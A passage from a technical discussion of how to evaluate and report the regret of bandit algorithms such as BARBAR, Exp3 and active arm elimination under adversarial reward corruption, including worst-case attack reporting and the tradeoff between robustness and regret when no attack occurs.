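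A bound of 500 on expected regret against X or Y is therefore consistent with the 700 in the table. Some guarantees do cover the higher number. Lykouris and colleagues' proof for active arm elimination with widened margins requires only that the true rewards stay close to their means. If each arm's true rewards are drawn in advance, one for each pull, the attack doesn't affect whether this condition holds, so the bound holds for all attacks within the budget at once. Yang and colleagues' bounds also hold for every set of flips, and their training procedure is deterministic. The proofs for BARBAR and Exp3 don't provide this guarantee, because they assume that the adversary can't foresee the learner's random choices.

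### Choosing what to report

Reporting the worst attack in a fixed set is simple and treats all learners alike, but the result depends on which attacks are in the set. CoLSTIM would look like a good second choice if the set had only the greedy and random attacks. The highest of several estimated means also overestimates the true highest mean on average. Suppose four attacks all have a true mean regret of 500, and single runs have a standard deviation of 100. With ten runs per attack, the highest of the four estimates averages about 533. Rerunning the worst attack with new seeds and reporting the mean of only those runs removes this error.

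An attack fitted to a particular algorithm usually causes it more regret than a generic attack, and so gives a tighter estimated lower bound on its worst-case regret. However, experimenters may search harder for weaknesses in a rival's algorithm than in their own, and low regret may mean only that the search was poor. A fair comparison requires the same search effort for every algorithm, and each fitted attack should also be tested on the other algorithms.

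Quantiles over runs show how much bad luck adds to the damage from a given attack. An evaluation can combine them with a search over attacks, for example by computing the 95% quantile for each attack and reporting the highest. A bound with a 5% failure probability limits this same number, so the two are directly comparable.

A curve of regret against C shows more than a result at one corruption level. In the cascading-bandit study, FTRL was excellent at 0% corruption but the worst learner above 5%, a change that testing at a single level would have missed. The curve's height matters as well as its slope, because BARBAR's flat line at 50,000 would look ideal if judged by slope alone. The learner's settings should stay the same along the curve unless C will be available to it in deployment.

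### Hostile and ordinary feedback

Most feedback isn't hostile. Ghaffari and colleagues cite an analysis in which Yelp's filter flagged about 16% of reviews as fake, and figures from Amazon that imply about 10%. A designer who considers only the worst case may accept a large loss when nobody attacks, in exchange for protection that is rarely needed. In the million-round example, BARBAR loses about 50,000 without an attack, while active arm elimination loses 1,110. If the only possible attack is the one with 266 units, active arm elimination has the lower expected regret unless the chance of an attack is above 49%.

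Protection that adds less regret can be worthwhile, though. Widening the margins of active arm elimination to allow for 266 units of corruption raises its regret without an attack from 1,110 to about 2,030. If an adversary uses the 266 units on the better arm, the wider margins reduce regret from 100,000 to about 2,440. They lower average regret if the chance of an attack is above roughly 0.9%.

The chance of an attack may change after the learner is deployed. A restaurant owner who discovers that a few hundred fake ratings can remove a competitor from the recommendations has a reason to post them, so data from before anyone knew of the weakness would underestimate the risk.

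Guarantees matter because an attacker can choose to strike where the learner is weakest. If 266 units of corruption are spread randomly over a million rounds, they shift the observed means by less than 0.0003 and do no noticeable harm. If the same amount is aimed at the better arm's first few hundred pulls, the learner loses nearly as much as it possibly could. An average over random corruption gives almost no weight to this case.

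A guarantee covers only the corruption budget that the designer chose. If the margins are widened to tolerate 266 units of corruption, an attacker who sets the better arm's rewards to 0 needs about 1,200 units to make the learner drop that arm. This is more than four times the amount originally needed, but only about 0.1% of what an attacker could change by altering one reward in every round.
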